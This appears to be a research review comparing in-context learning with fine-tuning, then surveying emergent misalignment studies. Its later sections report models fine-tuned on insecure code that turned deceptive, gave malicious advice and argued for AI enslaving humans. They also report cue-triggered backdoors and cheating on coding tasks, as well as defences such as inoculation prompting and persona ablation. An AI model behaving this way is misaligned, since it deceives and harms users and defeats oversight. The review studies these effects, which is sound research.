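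*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause of the gap in the training data, and tries to narrow it in vision-language models by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It cites evidence that fine-tuning small models on a stronger model's solutions can improve their reasoning more than applying RL to them directly.

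## The same examples in the prompt and in fine-tuning compared

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models generalise more broadly from examples in a prompt or from fine-tuning on the same examples, partly because many early comparisons used models of different sizes. According to Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, most of these comparisons prompted large models such as GPT-3 but fine-tuned much smaller ones such as RoBERTa-large, which has one five-hundredth as many weights. The larger model might have generalised better with either method.

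### What a fair comparison needs

The two methods should at least start from the same model and use the same examples. They also need well-chosen settings, because a poor choice of step size or number of epochs (passes through the data) can make fine-tuning look worse than it is. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, report that models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights learned hidden patterns much better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples. But Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, object that this fine-tuning lasted only one epoch. In their comparison, Shen and colleagues instead fine-tuned for too long.

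A fair comparison also needs a measure that means the same thing for both methods. Their losses can't be compared directly, because a prompted model and a fine-tuned one have different weights and receive different inputs. Ghosh and colleagues test whether each model gives grammatical strings a lower loss than ungrammatical ones. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a random grammatical string has a lower loss than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

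Suppose a fine-tuned model has losses of 0.9 and 1.1 on two grammatical strings, and 1.0 and 1.2 on two ungrammatical ones. The original model, with examples in its prompt, has losses of 1.5 and 1.6 on the grammatical strings, and 1.8 and 1.9 on the ungrammatical ones. The fine-tuned model has lower losses on the grammatical strings but ranks only three of the four grammatical-ungrammatical pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. The prompted model ranks all four correctly, for an AUC of 1.

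Computing costs are harder to match. Fine-tuning is expensive once, while a long prompt adds to the cost of every query.

### The reversal curse

The best-known difference between the two methods comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. The table gives the largest model's percentage of correct answers to newly worded questions.

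| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on text that gave Barrington's name before her film, the model could often describe her but could not name the film's director. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random wrong one. Model size made no difference, and training the smallest GPT-3 on a dataset more than ten times larger didn't help either.

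When the fact was in the prompt, however, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. This control was easier than the fine-tuning test because the prompt contained the relevant statement and three demonstrations of the reversal, while the fine-tuned model had to retrieve one fact out of 90.

The training loss offers an explanation. For a document that puts $A$ before $B$, it is roughly

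$$L = -\log p_\theta(A) - \log p_\theta(B \mid A)$$

The reversed question depends on $p_\theta(A \mid B)$, which doesn't appear in the fine-tuning loss. Bayes' rule relates it to $p_\theta(B \mid A)$, but a network computes the two from different inputs, and nothing in the loss makes them agree. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may store information about $B$ in the model's representation of $A$ without changing its representation of $B$. When the fact is in the prompt, attention can use both $A$ and $B$, so their order matters much less.

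If the loss is the cause, changing what the model predicts in training should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and reported much better performance on reversal tasks.

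Pretrained knowledge shows a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI hasn't published the training data and may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals.

### Four sets of invented facts

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares the two methods more closely. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt with an instruction to use it. They scored its answers by comparing the probabilities it gave to several possible answers, without showing it the list. The datasets used invented facts and nonsense words so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

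| Dataset | Training material | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different openings | Reverse the comparison |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples, each with two statements about three groups | Draw the conclusion |
| Celebrities | 3,600 sentences, all paraphrases of Berglund and colleagues' 90 facts | Name the person described |
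| Hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects | Rephrase, reverse or combine facts, or reason about a barely mentioned category |

The contrast was largest for the celebrities. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt, but scored close to zero after plain fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

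Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the comparisons. The researchers suspected that the nonsense words in them were the reason, so they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense too, and prompting became much less accurate. Learning from a long prompt seems to depend partly on useful prior knowledge of the words in it.

In the syllogisms, a model might read "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", then choose "All troff are yomp" from six statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better than fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning links words that occur in similar sentences, which happens to give the right conclusion for some kinds of syllogism but fails for others, for instance when "all" becomes "some".

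The hierarchy has the structure of real categories, with invented words in place of the real ones. If "gruds" means dogs, "abmes" means mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded, a model that learns that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answers were properties of other categories in the dataset, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising which words tend to end a sentence.

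Prompting was again better overall here, but by varying amounts. Plain fine-tuning beat chance even on reversals, unlike in the celebrity dataset. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues point out that related facts can also help a model get reversals right. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, and this makes "eagles are birds" more likely.

Neither method did well on categories for which the training data gave only one fact, the larger group they belonged to. Prompting barely helped, perhaps partly because the researchers included only about one in eight documents from their largest datasets, to keep long prompts from confusing the model. If the one fact about a category appeared in a single document, the prompt would have contained it only about an eighth of the time, whereas fine-tuning used all the documents.

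The advantage of prompting doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse on some tests, including the syllogisms, with the hierarchy in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning.

The researchers also ran preliminary tests on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. One rule turns $c\,x^e$ into $(c+e)\,x^{e+2}$, so $3x^4$ becomes $7x^6$. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning improved while prompting stayed much the same.

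### Adding inferences to the training data

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write the reversed version down for later training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning, in two ways:

- They gave a model one sentence and asked for rephrasings and inferences. From "trillips are taller than zax" it could produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
- They gave a model the whole training set, picked out one document, and asked for everything that followed from that document in combination with the rest.

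They then fine-tuned on the original text and the inferences together. On the celebrities, fine-tuning now did about as well as prompting. It also improved greatly on the comparisons and syllogisms, and did better than prompting in many of the hierarchy tests. Scores rose even on questions that only rephrased a trained fact.

The new sentences add no information beyond what the old ones implied. But they put the reversed order into the loss, so training directly raises $p_\theta(A \mid B)$. The model also learns to predict the conclusion of a syllogism as a sentence, instead of having to work it out from two facts in its weights.

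How the new sentences are arranged matters too. If a document contains a fact and then its reversal, the model can predict the reversal from the text just before it and has little left to learn. For a token with score $z$ and probability $p$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If the earlier sentence raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.98, the size of the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.02. Splitting documents into separate sentences prevents this drop, and it consistently improved fine-tuning on the expanded data. Without the added inferences, splitting sometimes made fine-tuning on the hierarchy worse, so the researchers left the documents whole when measuring plain fine-tuning on it.

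One weakness is that the single-sentence prompt included examples of reversals, so the researchers had told the model to produce the kind of inference they would test. However, they requested only logical consequences in the whole-dataset prompt, which generally worked best on the hierarchy. The method also takes extra computation, since the model has to reread the training set for each document.

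### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues reach a different conclusion using strings of meaningless symbols. They made six artificial languages by combining two grammars with three sets of symbols. In one language, a 2 can appear only between a 1 and a 3. They gave a model up to 1,024 strings without instructions, then tested whether it could distinguish new grammatical strings from versions with a single error.

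The experiments used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning. Each fine-tuning result came from the best of 50 epochs. Repeating the examples in the prompt, up to 16 times, only made the results worse.

Given enough strings, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. Prompting results varied far more between models, with the average AUC for up to 32 examples ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better than prompting in most of the models, and its lead grew as the number of strings increased. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

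The choice of symbols affected prompting more than the choice of grammar did. Prompting did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining, much as Gemini did worse when the celebrities had nonsense names. Fine-tuning can adjust the vectors of rare tokens, while prompting leaves them unchanged.

To test generalisation beyond the training language, the researchers changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

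It is easy to read too much into this result, because the training strings contain no evidence about the changed rules. A model that had learned the original language perfectly ought to treat many strings of the new one as errors. In the celebrity dataset, the right answer follows from the training data, so although both tests are called "out-of-distribution", only the celebrity test shows whether a model can infer what its examples imply.

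### Equal scores, different mistakes

Mosbach and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary language, using OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights and usually 16 examples. In two of their tasks, MNLI and RTE, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. They tested out-of-distribution generalisation on pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". A model that had learned to rely on shared words would get these wrong.

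The table shows how far fine-tuning was ahead of prompting on this test, in percentage points.

| Weights | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuned models can therefore generalise as well as prompted ones, or better. But their lead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters disappeared at 30 billion, and much of it came from how little the smaller models learned from a prompt. On the MNLI version of the test, most prompted models did no better than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

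For these figures, the researchers stopped fine-tuning when the model did best on ordinary examples. For their main plots, they chose the point where it did best on the out-of-distribution test, which favours fine-tuning. They also showed that 50 out-of-distribution examples were enough to find that point, so choosing it this way might be realistic for someone who knows what kind of change to expect.

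A model may learn different things from examples in its prompt and from fine-tuning on them, even when both make it equally accurate. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it falls. The main model, Llama-3-8B, learned about equally fast from prompts and from fine-tuning, with up to 200 examples per label. Confavreux and colleagues then recorded its answers to all 10,000 possible pairs.

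With few examples, the prompted model tended to give a pair the same label as an earlier example that shared one of its numbers. It also tended to label pairs by whether the first or second number was larger, as if the task were to compare them. The fine-tuned model had some of the same tendencies, but its tendency to compare the numbers was weaker.

The order of the examples could override the numbers. When the labels alternated strictly between the two classes, the prompted model gave every query the next label in the alternation, even if the query appeared in the prompt with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

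The methods also left different traces inside the model. After fine-tuning, the vectors in the middle layers fell into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. After prompting, they kept more information about the individual numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that discarding such information might explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well from few examples. They haven't tested this by preventing the loss of information and measuring generalisation again. (Chan and colleagues' earlier contrast between following rules and relying on resemblance also found that the two kinds of learning differ.)

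### Why the results differ

The best explanation for the conflicting results is that fine-tuning works better when the test requires the kind of prediction that the loss trained. New strings from a trained language meet this condition, as do new sentence pairs with the same two labels. A reversed fact does not, because it requires a probability that the loss did not train. The explanation also fits the success of adding inferences to the training data, since the model is then trained on the predictions that the test requires. Even if in-context learning were a form of gradient descent on a hidden model, it would not have to share this limit, because the facts are still in the prompt when the model answers the question.

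But the distinction between facts and patterns can't fully explain the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting also did better on the invented mathematical procedure, which is a pattern, when there were few examples. Only fine-tuning kept improving on that task as more examples were added. The length of training also matters, and one epoch may be too little to judge fine-tuning by.

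Model size probably accounts for some of the rest. Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests in the smaller Gemini model, and matched it only in the largest OPT model. The largest model in the artificial-language study had 13 billion weights. However, size is an imperfect guide, since Mistral-7B learned that study's languages from a prompt better than Mistral-12B did.

Little of this evidence comes from recent models. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues used only Gemini 1.5 Flash models, which date from 2024. Confavreux and colleagues included Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025 and found the same preferences in prompting, though several of these newer models were less accurate than Llama-3-8B.

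Ordinary fine-tuning would still train a newer model to predict each fact in only one order, so there is reason to expect the reversal curse to persist. A reasoning model might partly work around it when answering. Asked who directed a film, it could list the directors it remembers and recall what each is known for, which is the order it was trained on. This would work only if it could recall the right name without the film as a cue. A matched test on the leading models of 2026 would need to be run both with and without reasoning.

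### Training on the examples in a prompt

Test-time training combines prompting and fine-tuning. Before answering a query, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the query's demonstrations, and it discards the changes afterwards. With eight demonstrations, it could construct eight training prompts, each using a different demonstration as the query and the other seven as examples. This would train the model to infer the answer from the examples, and the prompt for the real query could still include all eight.

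According to *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024), prompting often needs less computation than fine-tuning when there are few examples. But the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the computation for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the amount of data. Ten times as many examples would therefore require 100 times as much computation for prompting and ten times as much for fine-tuning.

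*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* also combines prompting with fine-tuning, because prompting does well with few examples but often stops improving as the data grow, while fine-tuning can do badly when data are scarce.

### Instructions in place of examples

Much of what a model reads in training describes how to do something without demonstrating it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn a procedure from such a description. For example, the training text might contain the code of a function called Blorp, which multiplies a number by 3, subtracts 7 and drops any minus sign. In the test, the model must give Blorp's output for 2, which is 1, without being shown the code.

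The problem resembles the reversal curse. Training on a program's code $s$ given its name $c$ reduces $-\log p_\theta(s \mid c)$. The test depends on $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$, the probability of an output $y$ given the name and an input $x$, which this training does not directly optimise.

Cook and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in two stages. The model first saw the code of 100 functions with 30 worked executions of each, then only the code of 100 other functions. It ran the second set of functions correctly 37% of the time, compared with zero before training and little or nothing after either stage alone. This result also required varying the wording around the code.

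Training on one program in the second stage worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of the function being run, or better. The comparison is fair because both sets of models had gone through the first stage, which included 3,000 executions. But the claim in the paper's subtitle that an instruction is worth 100 examples leaves out those executions. Putting the code in the prompt was still more reliable than training on it.

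The reversal experiments included something like the first stage, presenting 30 facts in both orders to show that reversal was possible, but this had no effect. Berglund and colleagues mixed those facts in with the others, whereas Cook and colleagues found that separate stages worked better than a single mixture. The reversal experiments also had far fewer cases to learn from. It would be worth testing whether a first stage with many facts in both orders makes later facts reversible.

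An instruction can also correct for unrepresentative examples. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet, using demonstrations in which some shifts were much more common than others. Accuracy depended heavily on the shift. Training on code that implements the ciphers made accuracy more even across shifts, and combining the code with the uneven demonstrations worked best.

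### A proposed rule for choosing

In October 2026, Chlon and Huang, in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, proposed a general rule for deciding whether data belong in a model's prompt or in its weights. They measure the benefit of either method in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 without the data and 1/2 with them, the cost of encoding the answer falls from three bits to one, a gain of two bits. On average, the gain has three parts:

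$$\text{gain} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Suppose the task has four equally common labels. The model at first gives each a probability of 1/8 and puts the other half of its probability on words that aren't labels. Learning which words are labels would raise the probability of the right answer to 1/4, a prior repair of one bit. The examples also contain enough information to identify the right label with certainty, which is worth another two bits. But the model gives that label a probability of only 1/2, so it loses one bit in using what it has stored. The total gain is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ bits. Prior repair would also explain how demonstrations with random labels can help.

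The equation is an identity, so experiments can't refute it, but whether it can pick the better method in practice needs testing. When the amounts of information are known exactly, an upper limit on one method's gain can sometimes show that the other must be better, without trying both. Chlon and Huang report that they could draw such a conclusion in only 61 of 160 possible cases, and that all 61 were correct. Nobody knows the amounts of information for ordinary text.

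Their other test needs no such knowledge, but it requires running both methods on held-out queries until one is clearly ahead. It picked the better method in 61,948 of 64,000 query sequences with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. No independent team has yet had time to check the rule, and success with GPT-2 does little to show how it would work for a current model with a long prompt.

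## When examples of narrow behaviour change behaviour in general

Exposure to narrow examples of bad behaviour can make a model broadly harmful or hostile, even on subjects the examples never covered. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user about the flaws. On tasks unrelated to coding, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

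### Insecure code and its controls

The training set had 6,000 examples. To measure how far the behaviour spread, the researchers asked open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The 6% rate better shows how far the behaviour spread, because nobody could have chosen those 48 questions for their results.

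*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore came from examples in which the assistant supplied flaws that nobody had asked for, rather than from practice at writing code or from the insecure code by itself.

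Such examples are as ambiguous as the six reviews. Both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests" fit every example. Suppose half of a malicious programmer's programs contain a flaw, compared with 1% of a helpful programmer's. By Bayes' rule, each flawed program multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50, so four of them outweigh starting odds of a million to one against. If the user has asked for a flaw, both programmers supply it, and the examples no longer distinguish between them. Gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds, but they show why a stated motive could matter so much when the code stays the same.

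### Harmless examples with broad effects

Harmless examples can also change behaviour broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists 81 questions for detecting this trait. Some ask directly what year it is, while others, such as where a seriously ill person should go, don't mention the period but can have answers that reveal it.

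The training data fit both a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", and a broader one, "write like someone from the nineteenth century". The model learned something close to the broader rule, even though no safety training discouraged it from learning the narrow one.

Another dataset from the same work contained 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Many people like Wagner, but only Hitler fits all 90 answers. The questions shared an unusual format. According to Dubiński and colleagues, when a prompt used that format, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and was broadly misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

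The idea that the model infers a character explains these cases well, but it fits others less neatly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular ones. They suggest that the model still infers bad intent from the answers, though it isn't obvious why unpopular taste in music would imply bad intent.

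Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more. Because good chemistry answers are poor evidence of a malicious author, some of the misalignment researchers measure may be ordinary forgetting, in which any further training weakens a model's earlier safety training.

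### The same effect from a prompt

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that a prompt can produce the effect without fine-tuning. They put narrow examples of bad behaviour in the prompt, then asked harmless questions on other subjects. They tested Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models. With 16 examples, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 1% to 24%, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and having models write out their reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

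The effect of size is less surprising given the flipped-label experiments, where larger models also more often followed the prompt over what they had learned in training. A model that is better at picking up patterns from a few examples also picks up bad behaviour from them more easily.

The 24% from 16 examples in a prompt is not directly comparable to the 20% from fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000. The two studies used different models, and changing the questions alone lowered the fine-tuning result from 20% to 6%. A prompted model also has the bad examples in its context whenever it answers, whereas a fine-tuned model usually gets only the question. When Betley and colleagues made their questions resemble the coding examples, GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 65%, which may be the closer comparison. Fine-tuning also affects every conversation, while the effect of examples in a prompt lasts only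 as long as they remain there.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety training and the tendency to follow the context. As they predicted, telling models to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling them to put the context first raised it. This is fairly weak support, since an instruction to be safe should reduce harmful answers whatever causes them. The explanation is also incomplete. A model could follow the context by giving bad answers only on the subject of the examples, and the conflict doesn't explain why it extends the pattern to unrelated questions. The bird names also had a broad effect, though they involve no conflict with safety.

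### Evidence for personas

In this research, a persona is a pattern of behaviour typical of a kind of speaker, such as a helpful assistant or a film villain. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, so a model needs some way to represent them. If fine-tuning strengthens the representation of a malicious speaker, the model's behaviour will change wherever it uses that representation. Bigelow and colleagues' belief-updating formula describes a similar shift as examples of a persona accumulate in the prompt.

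Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for these representations in *Persona Vectors*. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they made steering vectors from the difference between a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait and when it was prompted to suppress it. Steering with such a vector can bring out or suppress the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports their finding that a model shows a trait more strongly when fine-tuning has moved it further along that trait's vector. Chen and colleagues also proposed checking a dataset against the vectors before training on it.

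*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines where the representations come from. The researchers studied four open models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

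Steering alone can't show that fine-tuning works through these representations. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by blocking the representation during training. He gave the model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences between the activations defined a small set of directions, $U$, which he could find before any harmful fine-tuning. He then removed those directions from each activation $h$ throughout training:

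$$h \leftarrow h - U U^\top h$$

This step reduced the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions from this step to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is the strongest evidence for the persona account, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked learning altogether rather than just generalisation. The experiments cover a single model and didn't reproduce the effect of a benign motive. Models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

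Another of Nadaf's results bears on whether a model learns a task or a kind of speaker. When he spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, broad misalignment increased by more than either the variety of the data or the sum of separately trained changes could explain. Bad medical advice alone could come from someone who is ignorant about medicine, but bad advice on four subjects is harder to explain without a fault in the adviser.

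The change may involve more than a switch of persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuned models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question several times under the same persona. We would not expect this if the models had simply switched from one character to another.

### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation and that talk of evil personas obscures it. They asked whether the original model's activations could predict which questions would later get bad answers. For each question they took the activation $a_x$ at the last token and measured its distance from $\mu$, the average activation for the training prompts, as 1 minus the cosine similarity:

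$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{a_x \cdot \mu}{\|a_x\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with 822 questions from real users, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73.

The figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. For each model, they reported the layer that worked best. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also used activations recorded before fine-tuning, but they predicted answers to individual questions, and their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. Both studies still show that the effect is uneven and that part of the unevenness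 exists before fine-tuning.

The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the code versions produced much less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of answers matters too. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

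Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with two ways of prompting, using four models and a broader set of questions. In the prompt, they either told the model to be evil or included eight openly evil answers.

| Method | Average evil score | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | 0.43 |

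They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona, because the effect of fine-tuning fades with distance and that of a prompt generally doesn't. In Olmo, one of the four models, however, the instruction gave a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning. The comparison is weak evidence about Afonin and colleagues' result, because the eight answers were evil across a range of general questions rather than bad in one narrow way. A prompt with narrow examples might produce a pattern closer to that of fine-tuning.

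Comparing datasets gives a better argument against one universal persona. Li and colleagues extracted the direction in which each dataset shifted a model's activations. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Nadaf found a closely shared direction across models, but all of those models were trained on bad advice.

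A prompt's distance from the training prompts predicts whether the model will answer it badly, but doesn't explain what the bad answer will contain. For example, a question about boredom may be close to the coding prompts, yet the model answers it with hostility rather than faulty code. To explain this, it seems necessary to assume that the model has some representation of the speaker. The evidence fits a model that learns to be a certain kind of speaker in contexts that resemble its training data, and it may learn several such speakers rather than one.

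### A speaker who appears on cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested this dependence on context by mixing insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. They asked the usual questions with no special prompt, and then with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as if it were code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. In the last row, which covers the educational dataset, the cue was a classroom setting instead.

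| Model and training data | No cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code on request | near 0 | 7.1 |

Replacing a tenth of the bad data with ordinary chat was enough to make GPT-4o look safe on the standard questions. If every training example contains insecure code, "always behave like this" and "behave like this when coding" fit the data equally well. Ordinary chats rule out the first, but they do much less to restrict what the model says when a cue such as coding is present. Its misaligned answers in those cases still included harmful advice, extreme views and deception.

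The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The last row of the table qualifies the original finding that a benign motive prevents emergent misalignment. The benign motive removed the misalignment on the standard test, but GPT-4.1 still showed some in a classroom setting. GPT-4o showed hardly any (0.3%).

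### Stating the reason in the training prompt

Researchers have turned the educational control into a general method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues tried this with maths problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught a model both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to answer new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

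*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining the behaviour away. If $s$ is the added instruction, the measure of how well it accounts for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$A(x, y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, s) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001 normally and 0.9 when told to. The loss from the choice of language is then 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so $A$ is 6.8. With the instruction, the model has almost nothing left to learn about answering in Spanish, but it still has to learn capitals.

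The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and unpopular tastes. In each case the model learned the narrow behaviour but showed far less broad misalignment. A prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them failed, so the effect depends on the content of the instruction.

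Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambiance always went with a high score. The test data reversed this pattern. A model trained without an added instruction relied on the ambiance and did badly. Adding an instruction during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy, because stating the shortcut left the model freer to learn the intended rule.

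If the explaining-away account is right, instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should also prevent it better when used in training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the strength of these two effects in four of their five tests. The exception was a base model that didn't follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat on coding tasks before training, yet training with them still reduced cheating, which the account doesn't predict. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

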